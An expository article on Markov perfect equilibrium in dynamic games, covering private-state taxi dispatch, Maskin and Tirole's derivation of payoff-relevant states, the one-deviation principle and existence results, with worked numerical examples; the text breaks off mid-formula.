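# Markov perfect equilibrium when each agent acts only on its own current state

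## Games over time, local states and the definition of the equilibrium

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a solution concept for games that last many periods. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. In such an equilibrium, every player chooses by looking only at the current state of the game, and no player could do better by choosing differently in any state. Economists use the concept to study firms that compete over years, and computer scientists use it for groups of agents that plan or learn alongside one another. All players see the same state in the usual version. The problem is harder when each player sees only its own part of the state and has to guess the rest.

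Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, illustrate the harder version with a taxi company. Each driver is an agent whose state is the cab's position. Clients call in with routes, and everyone knows what each route pays. The dispatcher wants to assign cabs to clients to maximize total profit, which requires knowing where the cabs are. Only the drivers know that, and a driver who wants more fares may lie about it.

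In an invented example, a client at the station will pay 20, and each kilometre of driving there empty costs 1. Driver A is one kilometre away and driver B is five. Sending A yields 19 and sending B yields 15, so a dispatcher who knows both locations sends A. If B falsely claims to be at the station, B gets the job and earns 15 instead of nothing, while the company as a whole earns 4 less. The lie also affects later periods, because whoever takes the job ends up at the client's destination, which may be near the next client or far away.

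### The model

Cavallo and colleagues describe each agent's situation as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker who acts repeatedly under uncertainty. The local model of agent i has four parts:

- S_i, the set of local states the agent can be in (for a driver, the possible positions of the cab);
- A_i, the set of actions, which always includes a "null action" of doing nothing;
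- τ_i(s_i, a_i, s_i′), the probability that the local state will be s_i′ next period if the agent takes action a_i in state s_i now;
- r_i(s_i, a_i), the reward for taking action a_i in state s_i, which is never negative.

The word "Markov" refers to the third item. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the cab got where it is.

The agents interfere with one another only in that some combinations of actions are impossible. For example, two cabs cannot carry the same client. In an extreme case, all agents need a single shared resource, so only one can act at a time. Given the dispatcher's instructions to all the cabs, each cab's next position depends only on its own current position and action. The model therefore excludes cabs delaying each other in traffic.

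The joint state s = (s_1, …, s_n) lists the local states of all n agents at one moment. If there are ten cabs and each can be in a hundred positions, there are 100^10 = 10^20 joint states, and each driver observes only their own cab's position.

Agents value a reward less the later it arrives. A reward of x that arrives t periods from now is worth γ^t x today, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a fare of 20 three periods from now is worth 14.58 today. A fare of 20 every period forever, starting today, is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, so an endless game still has finite payoffs.

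The dispatcher is an instance of what economists call a planner. In the main part of Cavallo and colleagues' analysis the planner knows every agent's local model and the joint state at the start. It looks for a policy π, a rule that turns each joint state into a feasible joint action, which makes the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_i γ^t r_i(s_i^t, π(s^t))

as large as possible from every starting point. Here s^t is the joint state t periods later, and the double sum adds up the discounted rewards of all agents. In principle the planner can work out the best policy before the first client calls. Using it is another matter, because the policy needs the current joint state as its input, and the planner has to ask the agents for that.

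### From planning to a game

Asking the agents for reports turns the planning problem into a game. In every period, each agent observes its own local state and sends the planner a report. The planner applies its policy to the reports, enforces the resulting joint action, and pays or charges each agent a transfer. Then the local states change and the next period begins. Since the planner enforces the actions, each agent chooses only its report. This is a kind of stochastic game, which moves from state to state with probabilities that depend on what the players do.

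The history of the game is everything that has happened in it so far. An agent's private history is the part it has seen, which here consists of its own past actions, its own past local states and the transfers it has received. A strategy σ_i assigns a message σ_i(h, s_i) to every private history h and every current local state s_i, including combinations that may never come up. "Tell the truth, but after three periods without a fare claim to be at the station" depends on history. "Always tell the truth", or σ_i(h, s_i) = s_i, ignores h, which makes it a Markov strategy. "Always claim to be at the station" is also a Markov strategy, since a Markov strategy need not be honest or sensible.

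Definitions of a Markov strategy vary slightly. In the lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, Farina (2024) calls a strategy Markovian if it depends on the current state and the date, and stationary if it depends on the state alone. The date matters when the game has a known last period. For example, a driver with ten minutes left on the shift should weigh a long trip differently from one who has just started. Cavallo and colleagues' game has no last period, and the truthful strategy they study is stationary.

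A strategy is a best reply to the other agents' strategies if no alternative would give the agent a higher expected payoff. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best reply to the others. This is a weak requirement for a game played over time. The expected payoff at the start weights each later situation by its probability, so plans for situations with probability zero do not affect it, and a Nash equilibrium may include absurd ones. Situations that occur with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium are on its path, and all others are off it. When all players see all past moves, the standard remedy is subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires mutual best replies after every possible history. This remedy is not enough when drivers cannot see one another's positions.

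### The three clauses

Cavallo and colleagues give a definition that they themselves label informal. Strategies σ_1*, …, σ_n* form a Markov perfect equilibrium if

(a) no agent can increase its expected payoff by deviating in any state reachable on or off the equilibrium path, given the other agents' strategies and its own beliefs about their local states and local models;

(b) each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule where possible;

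(c) each strategy depends only on the agent's own local state.

Clause (a) can also be put in symbols. Write b_i(h) for what agent i believes about the others after private history h, and U_i for its expected discounted payoff from that moment on. Then for every agent i, every local state s_i, every private history h and every alternative strategy σ_i′,

U_i(σ_i*, σ_−i* | s_i, b_i(h)) ≥ U_i(σ_i′, σ_−i* | s_i, b_i(h)),

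where σ_−i* stands for the strategies of everyone except i. The alternative σ_i′ may use history as freely as it likes. Clause (c) limits what agents do in equilibrium, and the equilibrium still has to survive comparison with cleverer plans that remember everything.

The equilibrium is "perfect" because of clause (a) and "Markov" because of clause (c). If clause (a) covered only states on the equilibrium path, an equilibrium could depend on plans that nobody would want to carry out if an unreached state occurred. Without clause (b), a driver could lose fares to the other cabs all week and still choose reports based on the belief that those cabs were all out of town. Without clause (c), drivers could base today's report on past favours and grudges, for instance by being honest only while the others leave them the airport runs.

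Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose driver B thinks A is equally likely to be near the station or far from it. B is certain to lose the next station fare if A is near, and has a one in five chance of losing it to some third cab if A is far. If B then loses the fare, the probability that A is near rises from 1/2 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6. The denominator, 0.6, is the overall probability that B loses the fare. When an observation has probability zero under the equilibrium strategies, the rule would require dividing by zero, which is the reason for the words "where possible". Cavallo and colleagues note that the rule generally applies on the equilibrium path.

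The clauses are more demanding together than they look separately. Under clause (b) a driver learns from experience where the other cabs probably are, but under clause (c) the driver's strategy makes no use of this knowledge. Clause (a) then requires that the driver could not do better by using it, and in many games the driver could. Suppose a driver is halfway between the station and the harbour, a client is waiting at each, and the driver must decide which location to report. Having just lost two station fares in a row, the driver has reason to think that another cab is waiting there, and so would do better to claim falsely to be at the harbour than at the station. A strategy that depends only on the driver's own position cannot take the lost fares into account, so it fails clause (a). The definition can therefore be met only where memory has no value to an agent, given how the others behave.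 Cavallo and colleagues meet this condition with transfers that make truthful reporting best for an agent whatever the other agents' states and models are, and they point out that the requirement of Bayesian updating then becomes irrelevant.

### One name, two uses

The definition has a longer history than the taxi example, and for most of that history no player's state was hidden. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced the underlying type of game, with two players, one of whom gained exactly what the other lost. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Stochastic game* describes Shapley's games as having a positive chance of stopping at every step. This has the same effect as discounting, because if play continues with probability γ at each step, a reward t steps ahead arrives with probability γ^t. Shapley proved that the discounted game has a value, an expected amount that one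 player can guarantee to win and the other can guarantee not to exceed, and that both players have optimal stationary strategies. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, started from this result and set out to treat games without discounting. Farina credits Fink (1964) and Takahashi (1964) with extending Shapley's result to any finite number of players, whose interests need not be opposed, in games with finitely many states and actions.

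The name came from economics, where Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole used it in a series of papers on competition between two firms. The third part, *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, III* (1987), was published a year before the first two. In Maskin and Tirole (1988), *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, I*, the firms take turns, and each commits to a price or quantity for two periods. When firm 2 moves, the only past choice that still affects either firm's profit is firm 1's current commitment. Firm 2's strategy is therefore a reaction function, R²(a¹), which gives its response to each choice a¹ that firm 1 might be committed to. The two reaction functions form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each firm's reaction always maximises its discounted profit, assuming both firms follow their reaction functions from then on.

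The state was obvious in those models. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) gave a general definition, which includes a way to derive the state from the history of any game in a large class. They define a Markov perfect equilibrium as "a subgame perfect equilibrium in which all players use Markov strategies". They restrict the definition to games with observable actions, in which all players know the whole history before they move. The state is therefore the same for every player, and the definition does not involve beliefs about hidden facts.

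Computer scientists have mostly kept to this sense. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) defines strategies π as a Markov perfect equilibrium if, in every state s, no agent i can raise V_i^π(s), its expected discounted reward from s onwards, by changing only its own strategy. With a single state and a discount factor of 0, this condition reduces to Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium belongs to the same complexity class as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, and is among the hardest problems in that class.

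A common state makes each player's problem much simpler. Neyman observes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that if all the other players use fixed stationary strategies, the remaining player faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The state that player sees contains everything needed to predict what the others will do next. A taxi driver who sees only one of ten positions lacks this information.

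Maskin and Tirole use a different term when players are incompletely informed about each other's preferences. A footnote in their 2001 paper gives "Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium" as the appropriate concept, in which players revise their beliefs about one another in the light of behaviour. The taxi drivers are in much the same position, since a cab's location is hidden and determines what its driver stands to earn from each job. Cavallo and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2001 paper and write "Markov perfect equilibrium", with the beliefs included in clauses (a) and (b). Anyone who reads their term in its 2001 sense will wrongly suppose that every driver can see where all the cabs are. Three years later, their *Efficient mechanisms with dynamic populations and dynamic types* (2009) described what a related scheme achieves as "within-period ex post incentive compatibility", also called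 "periodic ex post incentive compatibility". This means that truthful reporting is a best reply whatever the history and the other agents' current states, as long as the others report truthfully.

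## Which facts about the past belong in the state

In the taxi game, the state is where the cabs are. Most applied work also starts from a state that the modeller has chosen. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of research on how firms compete over time, lets each firm's strategy depend only on a given list of variables. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) defines a Markov perfect equilibrium using stationary rules that determine a player's action from a given state and a private shock to the player's payoff.

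The choice of state matters because a strategy that depends on history becomes a Markov strategy if the modeller adds the right piece of history to the state. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) discusses this problem using a game between a chain store and a series of possible competitors. Each period, a new competitor decides whether to enter the chain's market, and if it does, the chain decides whether to fight or accommodate it. Each competitor knows only what happened in the previous period. In one family of equilibria, the chain fights half of the competitors that enter, whatever has happened before, and competitors are more likely to enter if the chain accommodated the last one. These equilibria count as Markov if the state includes the previous outcome, even though that outcome affects nobody's current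 payoffs. Without it, the only Markov perfect equilibrium is one in which every competitor enters and the chain never fights.

Maskin and Tirole's 2001 paper removes this freedom by deriving the state from the actions and payoffs of the game.

### From histories to states

The construction applies to games in which everyone sees all past actions. A history h lists the actions taken so far, a future f lists the actions from now on, and player i's utility u_i(h, f) depends on both. Chance events count as the actions of an extra player called nature. The derivation has three steps.

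1. Sort the histories at each date into classes. Two histories may share a class only if they leave every player with the same available actions, now and later.
2. Check that the grouping is consistent. Suppose all players except i look only at the class of the history when they choose. However they play within that limit, player i must have the same preferences over its own plans after any two histories in a class. This must hold for every player.
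3. Take the coarsest consistent grouping, which is the one with the largest classes. Each of its classes is a state.

Player i has "the same preferences" after two histories when the player's expected utilities after one equal a positive multiple of those after the other, plus a constant. The player then ranks both risky and certain plans the same way after either history.

Consistency alone excludes very little. Suppose two firms set prices every week, and costs and demand never change. One could sort histories by whether either firm has ever undercut the other. This grouping is consistent, because if a firm's rival reacts only to undercutting, the firm has no reason to track anything else. Putting all histories of the same length into a single class is also consistent, because if the rival ignores the past, the past does not affect future profits. The single class is coarser, so past undercutting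 does not belong in the state. Maskin and Tirole call the excluded behaviour "bootstrapping", in which each player conditions on a variable only because the others do.

Consistency also implies that if all other players use Markov strategies, the remaining player has a Markov strategy among its best replies, even when it can use the whole history. *Recitation 6 Notes* (Gitmez, 2017) states this result for a closely related definition.

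### Why there is only one coarsest grouping

The third step would be ambiguous if a game had several coarsest groupings. This looks possible at first, because many pairs of groupings are not comparable. For example, if there are four histories, numbered 1 to 4, and grouping P puts only 1 and 2 together while grouping Q puts only 2 and 3 together, neither grouping is coarser than the other.

Maskin and Tirole prove that the coarsest consistent grouping is nevertheless unique. Intuitively, if the other players remember less, a player needs to remember no more than before. Suppose P and Q are both consistent, and consider the grouping that puts 1, 2 and 3 together. Players who treat all three alike also treat 1 and 2 alike, so by the consistency of P, player i has the same preferences after 1 as after 2. They also treat 2 and 3 alike, so by the consistency of Q, player i has the same preferences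 after 2 as after 3. Player i therefore has the same preferences after all three, so the larger class is consistent. Any two consistent groupings can be combined this way, so two different groupings cannot both be coarsest.

### A practical test

Checking consistency directly means going through every strategy that the other players might use. Maskin and Tirole offer a shortcut. Histories h and h′ pass their test if the same actions remain available after both and if, for each player i, there are a number α > 0 and a function β such that

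u_i(h′, f) = α u_i(h, f) + β(a_−i) for every future f,

where a_−i stands for the other players' current actions. Both α and β may differ from player to player. Multiplying all of a player's utilities by α leaves their ranking unchanged. Adding β(a_−i) leaves it unchanged as well, since a player has no influence on what the others do at the same moment.

Suppose Ada and Ben run food stalls at a festival. On the last day, each chooses between the square and the beach without knowing the other's choice. They attract bigger crowds when they are side by side. The day before, Ada either did nothing special, bought a second oven or printed flyers for the beach. The oven doubles her takings and lets her sell pastries to Ben, which earns her 1 if he is in the square and 4 if he is at the beach. The flyers add 2 to her profit if both stalls are at the beach. Ben's profits depend on where the stalls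 are but not on what Ada did the day before. Ada's profits on the last day are as follows.

| Ada's action the day before | Ada's place | Ben in the square | Ben at the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | Square | 3 | 0 |
| Nothing special | Beach | 1 | 2 |
| Bought the oven | Square | 7 | 4 |
| Bought the oven | Beach | 3 | 8 |
| Printed flyers | Square | 3 | 0 |
| Printed flyers | Beach | 1 | 4 |

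The profits with the oven equal 2 times the profits without it, plus 1 if Ben is in the square or 4 if he is at the beach. This meets the test with α = 2, so "nothing special" and "bought the oven" are the same state. In both cases Ada should choose the square if Ben goes there with probability above 1/2.

The flyers fail the test because no single α fits both of Ben's choices. If Ben is in the square, Ada gains 2 by being there too, with or without flyers, which requires α = 1. If he is at the beach, she loses 2 by choosing the square without flyers and 4 with them, which requires α = 2. With flyers, she should choose the square only if Ben goes there with a probability above 2/3. If that probability is 0.6, she should choose the square without flyers and the beach with them. The state on the last day is therefore whether Ada printed flyers. The oven made her much richer, but it is not part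 of the state because it does not change how she ranks her options.

The test covers every action, including those that no sensible player would choose. Suppose Ada could also stay closed and earn 0, and that in one history she had signed a contract that fines her 5 for doing so. She always earns more at the beach than by staying closed, so the fine never affects her choice. It still changes her utilities in a way that no α and β can reproduce, so it enters the state. Maskin and Tirole mention two ways to avoid this. One is to delete strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. The other, which they credit to Mertens, is to treat two situations as equivalent whenever the best replies are the same. They prefer their own version but call the choice "a matter of taste", and they report that Mertens's version would have given the same equilibria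 in every economic application they had seen.

### When the test and the definition agree

Maskin and Tirole prove that the test gives exactly the coarsest consistent grouping under three conditions:

- Simultaneous non-degeneracy: when two players move in the same period, each can affect the other's decision. More exactly, for any two histories with the same available actions, each player has moves that make the other's decision problem after one history differ from its problem after the other.
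- Forward sequential non-degeneracy: each player who moves now can affect the decision of every player who moves in the next period, whatever the remaining players do.
- Overlapping payoffs: for any two histories, and any fixed play by the others after each, a player who is about to move can find a way to play after each history that gives it the same total payoff. Random choices are allowed.

Simultaneous non-degeneracy is enough to ensure that histories that pass the test belong to the same state. The other two conditions ensure the converse, that histories in the same state pass the test.

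β cannot also depend on what the other players do in later periods, because those players may be responding to player i. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and player 2 then does best to answer Top with Left and Bottom with Right. Player 1's utility after history h′ is the same as after h, except that it is 2 lower if player 2 plays Left and 1 higher if player 2 plays Right. Since Top leads to Left and Bottom to Right, Top is worth 2 less after h′ and Bottom 1 more. This is enough to make player 1 switch from Top to Bottom, so h and h′ must be different states.

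The test can also separate histories needlessly when forward sequential non-degeneracy fails. In another of their examples, player 3 moves last, just after player 2, and faces the same decision whatever has happened. If player 3 plays L, player 2 gets 1 more after player 1's action B than after A. Player 2 can't affect player 3's decision, so player 2 has no reason to act differently after A than after B, and the two belong to the same state. The test separates them because the extra 1 depends on player 3's later action. The festival example avoids both problems, since no one moves after the last day.

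### How the labelling of actions affects the state

Gitmez discusses a savings problem in which the state depends on how one describes the actions. Each period, a person decides how much wealth to consume. They care more about the present than their earlier selves would have wanted, so saving is a game between their present and future selves. If an action is an amount of money, wealth belongs in the state because it determines which amounts the person can afford.

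If an action is instead a fraction of wealth, and utility is the logarithm of consumption, doubling the person's wealth adds the same constant to the utility of every plan, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Wealth then drops out of the state, and all histories are equivalent. If each self gives consumption s periods ahead a weight of 0.5 × 0.9^s, then by Gitmez's formula every self in the only Markov perfect equilibrium consumes (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18%, of its wealth. A Markov strategy may prescribe consuming 10% of wealth when the person is poor and 30% when the person is rich if actions are amounts, but not if they are fractions, even though the person faces the same problem.

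Maskin and Tirole require exactly the same actions to be available after two equivalent histories. They remark that one could instead match the actions one to one, but they left this out to keep the notation simple. Greinecker's later dissertation, *Foundations of dynamic games*, showed that relabelling actions in ways that do not affect payoffs can change the result of their construction. The dissertation supplies a standard labelling that solves this problem for a large class of games.

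### Different states for different players

Players who have seen the same history may still need to remember different things about it. In Maskin and Tirole's first example, player 1 chooses A, B or C. Players 2 and 3 both see this choice and then move at the same time, player 2 choosing Top or Bottom and player 3 choosing Left or Right. Neither affects the other's decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that player 2 gains 1 by choosing Top rather than Bottom after A or B, but loses 1 by doing so after C. Player 3 gains 1 by choosing Left rather than Right after A, but loses 1 by doing so after B or C.

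Player 2 only needs to know whether player 1 chose C, so its classes are {A, B} and {C}. Player 3 only needs to know whether player 1 chose A, so its classes are {A} and {B, C}. Player 3 behaves differently after A and after B, but this makes no difference to player 2.

The result changes if the two players affect each other. Suppose choosing Top reduces player 2's payoff by an extra 3 whenever player 3 plays Right. After A, player 3 plays Left, and player 2 still gains 1 from Top. After B, player 3 plays Right, and player 2 loses 2 from Top. Player 2 now has to distinguish A from B because player 3 does. If player 2's move mattered to player 3 in a similar way, player 3 would have to distinguish B from C, and both players would need to know exactly what player 1 did. Maskin and Tirole prove more generally that under simultaneous non-degeneracy, all players who move in the same period have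 the same classes. Without that condition there is still a unique coarsest solution, but it has a separate grouping for each player. Strategies that depend only on a player's own state are therefore most natural where the players have little effect on one another's decisions.

A fact can also be irrelevant now but relevant later. In another example, player 1 chooses between U and D, player 2 moves next, and player 3 moves last. Player 1's choice doesn't affect player 2's decision but does affect player 3's, so it is left out of the state when player 2 moves and has to be included again when player 3 moves. This can happen because player 3 has no effect on player 2's decision. Maskin and Tirole rule it out by requiring, in addition to simultaneous non-degeneracy, that players who move in the next period can always affect the decisions of those who move now. The next state then depends only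 on the current state and the current actions, which Cavallo and colleagues assume from the start for each cab.

### Whether the date belongs in the state

The classes so far contain only histories of the same length, so a Markov strategy may depend on the date. To get stationary strategies, Maskin and Tirole let histories of different lengths share a class and then look for the coarsest consistent grouping as before. In a game with a repeating cycle, the state generally still includes the position in the cycle, so an ice-cream seller would need to know the month but not the year.

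The date can be useful even in a game that looks the same in every period. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2012) gives an example with three players who try to form a coalition of two. In each period a randomly chosen player makes an offer to one of the others. If the other accepts, the game ends. If not, the next period begins with a new random draw. In the coalitions (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), the player listed first gets 9 and the player listed second gets 3. The player left out gets 0. Each player therefore makes their offer to the partner with whom they would get 9.

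Before the draw, a player who expects the next offer to be accepted has an expected payoff of (9 + 3 + 0)/3 = 4. Let the discount factor γ be 0.8. If everyone always accepts, rejecting an offer is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, more than the 3 from accepting. If everyone always rejects, rejecting is worth 0, so it is better to accept. So there is no stationary equilibrium without random choices. There is an equilibrium, however, in which players accept in odd periods and reject in even ones. In an even period, rejecting is worth 3.2 because the next offer will be accepted. In an odd period, rejecting means waiting two periods for an accepted offer, which is worth only 0.64 × 4 = 2.56, so it is better to accept 3. Swapping odd and even gives another equilibrium.

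Odd and even periods do not differ in any way that affects payoffs. Each player pays attention to the date only because the others do. The coarsest grouping was supposed to rule this out, but it does not here because the original construction never compares histories of different lengths. Under the stationary version, players have to choose at random instead. By Bhaskar and colleagues' formula, they accept each offer with probability 3(1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.75 when γ = 0.8.

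### Infinitely many histories

Maskin and Tirole's proof of uniqueness assumes that there are only finitely many histories of each length. This assumption fails if a firm can set any price between 0 and 100. It also doesn't help with stationary strategies in an endless game, where histories of all lengths have to be compared at once. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, gave a single proof that covers both cases.

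The proof uses Ore's 1942 theorem on combining any number of groupings, even infinitely many. In the combined grouping, two histories share a class exactly when a finite chain of histories connects them, with each neighbouring pair sharing a class in at least one of the original groupings. The argument about histories 1, 2 and 3 then applies to each link, however many histories there are. A unique coarsest consistent grouping therefore exists, whether or not strategies may depend on the date. Greinecker allows each player its own grouping throughout. The method requires time to be divided into separate periods. In differential games, where players act continuously, a set of strategies may fail to determine what happens, and the players then have no well-defined preferences over their strategies.

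## Optimality in every state, including states that play never reaches

Once the state is defined, a Markov strategy lists an action for each state. Clause (a) of the definition requires every listed action to be optimal, including those for states that play never reaches. The actions planned for those states matter because other players respond to them.

Suppose an entrant is considering whether to enter a market monopolized by an incumbent. The discount factor is 0.9. In state 0 the entrant is outside the market, and each period it chooses Out, which leaves the state unchanged, or In, which moves the game permanently to state 1. Whichever it chooses, it earns 0 that period and the incumbent earns 2. In state 1 only the incumbent has a choice. Each period it can Fight, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0, or Accommodate, which gives each firm 1. If both firms use stationary strategies,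 their discounted payoffs are as follows.

| Strategies | Entrant, from state 0 | Incumbent, from state 0 | Incumbent, from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out, Fight | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| In, Fight | −9 | 2 | 0 |
| Out, Accommodate | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| In, Accommodate | 9 | 11 | 10 |

"Out, Fight" is a Nash equilibrium of the game that starts in state 0. If the incumbent would fight forever, the entrant would lose 1 per period from the next period on. Entry is therefore worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the entrant stays out. As long as the entrant stays out, the incumbent earns 20 whatever it plans to do in state 1. Both strategies are Markov, so the Markov restriction does not exclude this equilibrium.

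But in state 1, the incumbent would not want to fight. It would earn 0 by always fighting, 1 by accommodating once and then returning to fighting, and 10 by always accommodating. An entrant that understands this expects the incumbent to accommodate, so entry is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. "In, Accommodate" is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, even though the incumbent would much prefer the entrant to believe the threat. Maskin and Tirole note that subgame perfect equilibrium rules out empty threats like this one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) equates subgame perfection with Bellman's principle of optimality, a rule from single-agent planning that the rest of a plan must be optimal from whatever state the plan has led to.

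Optimality on average is a much weaker requirement. Suppose the game starts in state 1 with probability 1% and in state 0 otherwise. Planning to fight then lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, out of about 20. "Out, Fight" is therefore within 0.1 of an equilibrium on average, although the incumbent loses 10 if the game starts in state 1. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, call an equilibrium "perfect" only if the equilibrium condition holds in every state. They point out that an algorithm that learns by playing may be unable to find such an equilibrium, because it may never visit some states.

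### The Bellman equations

To check a strategy in every state, one needs to know what it is worth in every state. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the players choose the joint action a in state s, r_i(s, a) player i's reward, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′. Player i's values satisfy one Bellman equation for each state:

V_i(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) [ r_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) ].

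The value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With finitely many states, this gives a system of linear equations with exactly one solution. For the incumbent under "Out, Fight", the equations are V(0) = 2 + 0.9 V(0) and V(1) = 0 + 0.9 V(1), so V(0) = 20 and V(1) = 0.

Now let Q_i(s, a_i) be player i's expected payoff from choosing a_i once in state s and then going back to its strategy, while the others follow theirs throughout:

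Q_i(s, a_i) = Σ_a_−i π_−i(s, a_−i) [ r_i(s, a_i, a_−i) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) V_i(s′) ].

The strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when

V_i(s) = max over a_i of Q_i(s, a_i), for every player i and every state s.

"Out, Fight" fails in state 1, where Q(1, Accommodate) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 is more than V(1) = 0. Under "In, Accommodate", V(1) = 10 and Q(1, Fight) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the incumbent has no reason to fight even once.

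The players' choices in each state must form a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game whose payoffs are the current rewards plus the discounted value of the next state.

### Why it is enough to check one deviation at a time

The condition above only rules out gains from changing a single action. With discounting and bounded rewards, the one-deviation principle implies that a player also cannot gain from a series of changes, however long, if no single change would help.

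To prove it, suppose that no single deviation helps player i in any state. Take any other plan, which may depend on the whole history, and let the player follow it for T periods before returning to the original strategy. In the last of these periods, the player is in some state s and has at most one deviation left. By assumption, this deviation is no better than following the original strategy from s onwards, so following the plan for T periods is no better than following it for T − 1. Repeating this argument down to zero periods shows that a plan that deviates for only finitely many periods never helps.

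Now suppose that following the plan forever would gain some amount g > 0. If two rewards in the same period can differ by at most D, the periods after the first T contribute at most γ^T D/(1 − γ) to this gain, and this bound approaches zero as T grows. For the incumbent, D = 2, and the periods after the first 51 contribute less than 0.1. Once T is large enough that the later periods contribute less than g, the player would already gain by following the plan for T periods and then returning. But a plan that returns after finitely many periods never helps, so g cannot be positive.

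Without discounting, the principle can fail. If a worker receives a prize only for working every day forever, never working passes the test because a single day's work achieves nothing, even though working every day is better.

The same reasoning bounds the total gain from repeated deviations. If a single deviation gains at most ε, a deviation t periods from now adds at most γ^t ε, and all deviations together add at most ε/(1 − γ). The incumbent that plans to fight reaches this bound. In state 1 it could gain 1 by accommodating once and 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 by accommodating forever.

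### Best replies to Markov strategies

Neyman observed that player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process when the other players all use stationary strategies. This is because averaging over their choices gives rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on the state and player i's own action. For example, if the incumbent fights with probability 0.3 in every period of state 1, the entrant expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per period there, and entry is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.

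With finitely many states and actions, such a problem always has an optimal strategy that is stationary and Markov. Start with any guess V at the best achievable value of each state, and update it by

(TV)(s) = max over a_i of [ r_i(s, a_i) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_i) V(s′) ].

If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their updates differ by at most γd, because the update multiplies future values by γ and taking a maximum cannot widen the gap. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single V* that satisfies V* = TV*. A player who always chooses an action that attains the maximum in this equation earns V*(s) from each state s and cannot gain by deviating once. By the one-deviation principle, no other plan does better, even one that uses the whole history.

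One can therefore look for a Markov perfect equilibrium by comparing Markov strategies only with one another. Players still cannot gain from the history-dependent deviations that clause (a) allows. Daskalakis and colleagues add that the best reply does not need random choices. A player may still have to randomize in equilibrium, because otherwise the others would want to change their strategies.

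The argument requires the other players' strategies to be fixed. Garrido-Merchán warns that it fails when those players are still learning. Their behaviour in a given state then changes over time, so knowing the state is no longer enough to predict what they will do.

### Existence in finite games

In 1964, Fink extended Shapley's result, proving that every finite discounted game has a stationary Markov perfect equilibrium. According to Deng and colleagues, his proof mainly uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The argument below is of this kind.

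1. Take any candidate values v_i(s) and any candidate strategies x_i(s), for all players and states.
2. For each player, state and action, calculate the expected reward plus the discounted candidate value of the next state, assuming the others use their candidate strategies.
3. Let the player's new value in each state be the highest of these amounts, and let its new strategy be any probability distribution over the actions that achieve it.

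When several actions tie, step 3 allows many new strategies, so the procedure maps each candidate to a set of candidates. This set is never empty, and it contains every mixture of its members because any mixture of best actions is also best. If a sequence of candidates converges, and so does a sequence of updates chosen from their sets, the limit of the updates belongs to the limit candidate's set. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some candidate belongs to its own set. Its values satisfy the Bellman equations and no single deviation helps, so it is a Markov perfect equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) describes a similar procedure for two players who take turns.

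The players may have to randomize. Hansen and Nie construct games with three players in a circle. In a version with simpler numbers, the discount factor is 1/2, and the player whose turn it is can pass or stop. If they pass, nobody earns anything that period and the turn moves to the next player. If they stop, the game ends and they get 1, the player before them in the circle gets 4, and the remaining player gets 0.

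If the next player is going to stop, passing is worth 4/2 = 2, so it is better to pass. If the next player is going to pass, it is better to stop. Everyone therefore wants to do the opposite of the next player, which is impossible for three players in a circle. In the only stationary equilibrium, each player passes with the probability x that makes stopping and passing equally good:

1 = 2(1 − x) + x²/8.

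The term 2(1 − x) covers the case in which the next player stops, and x²/8 covers the case in which both other players pass and the turn comes back three periods later. The solution is x = 8 − √56, or about 0.517. Since this number is irrational, a computer using fractions can only approximate the equilibrium.

Deng and colleagues prove existence in a different way, using a rule that shifts probability towards better actions. Let g(a_i) be the amount that player i would gain by always choosing a_i in state s, or zero if it would not gain. The rule changes the probability of a_i to

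[π_i(s, a_i) + g(a_i)] / [1 + Σ_b g(b)],

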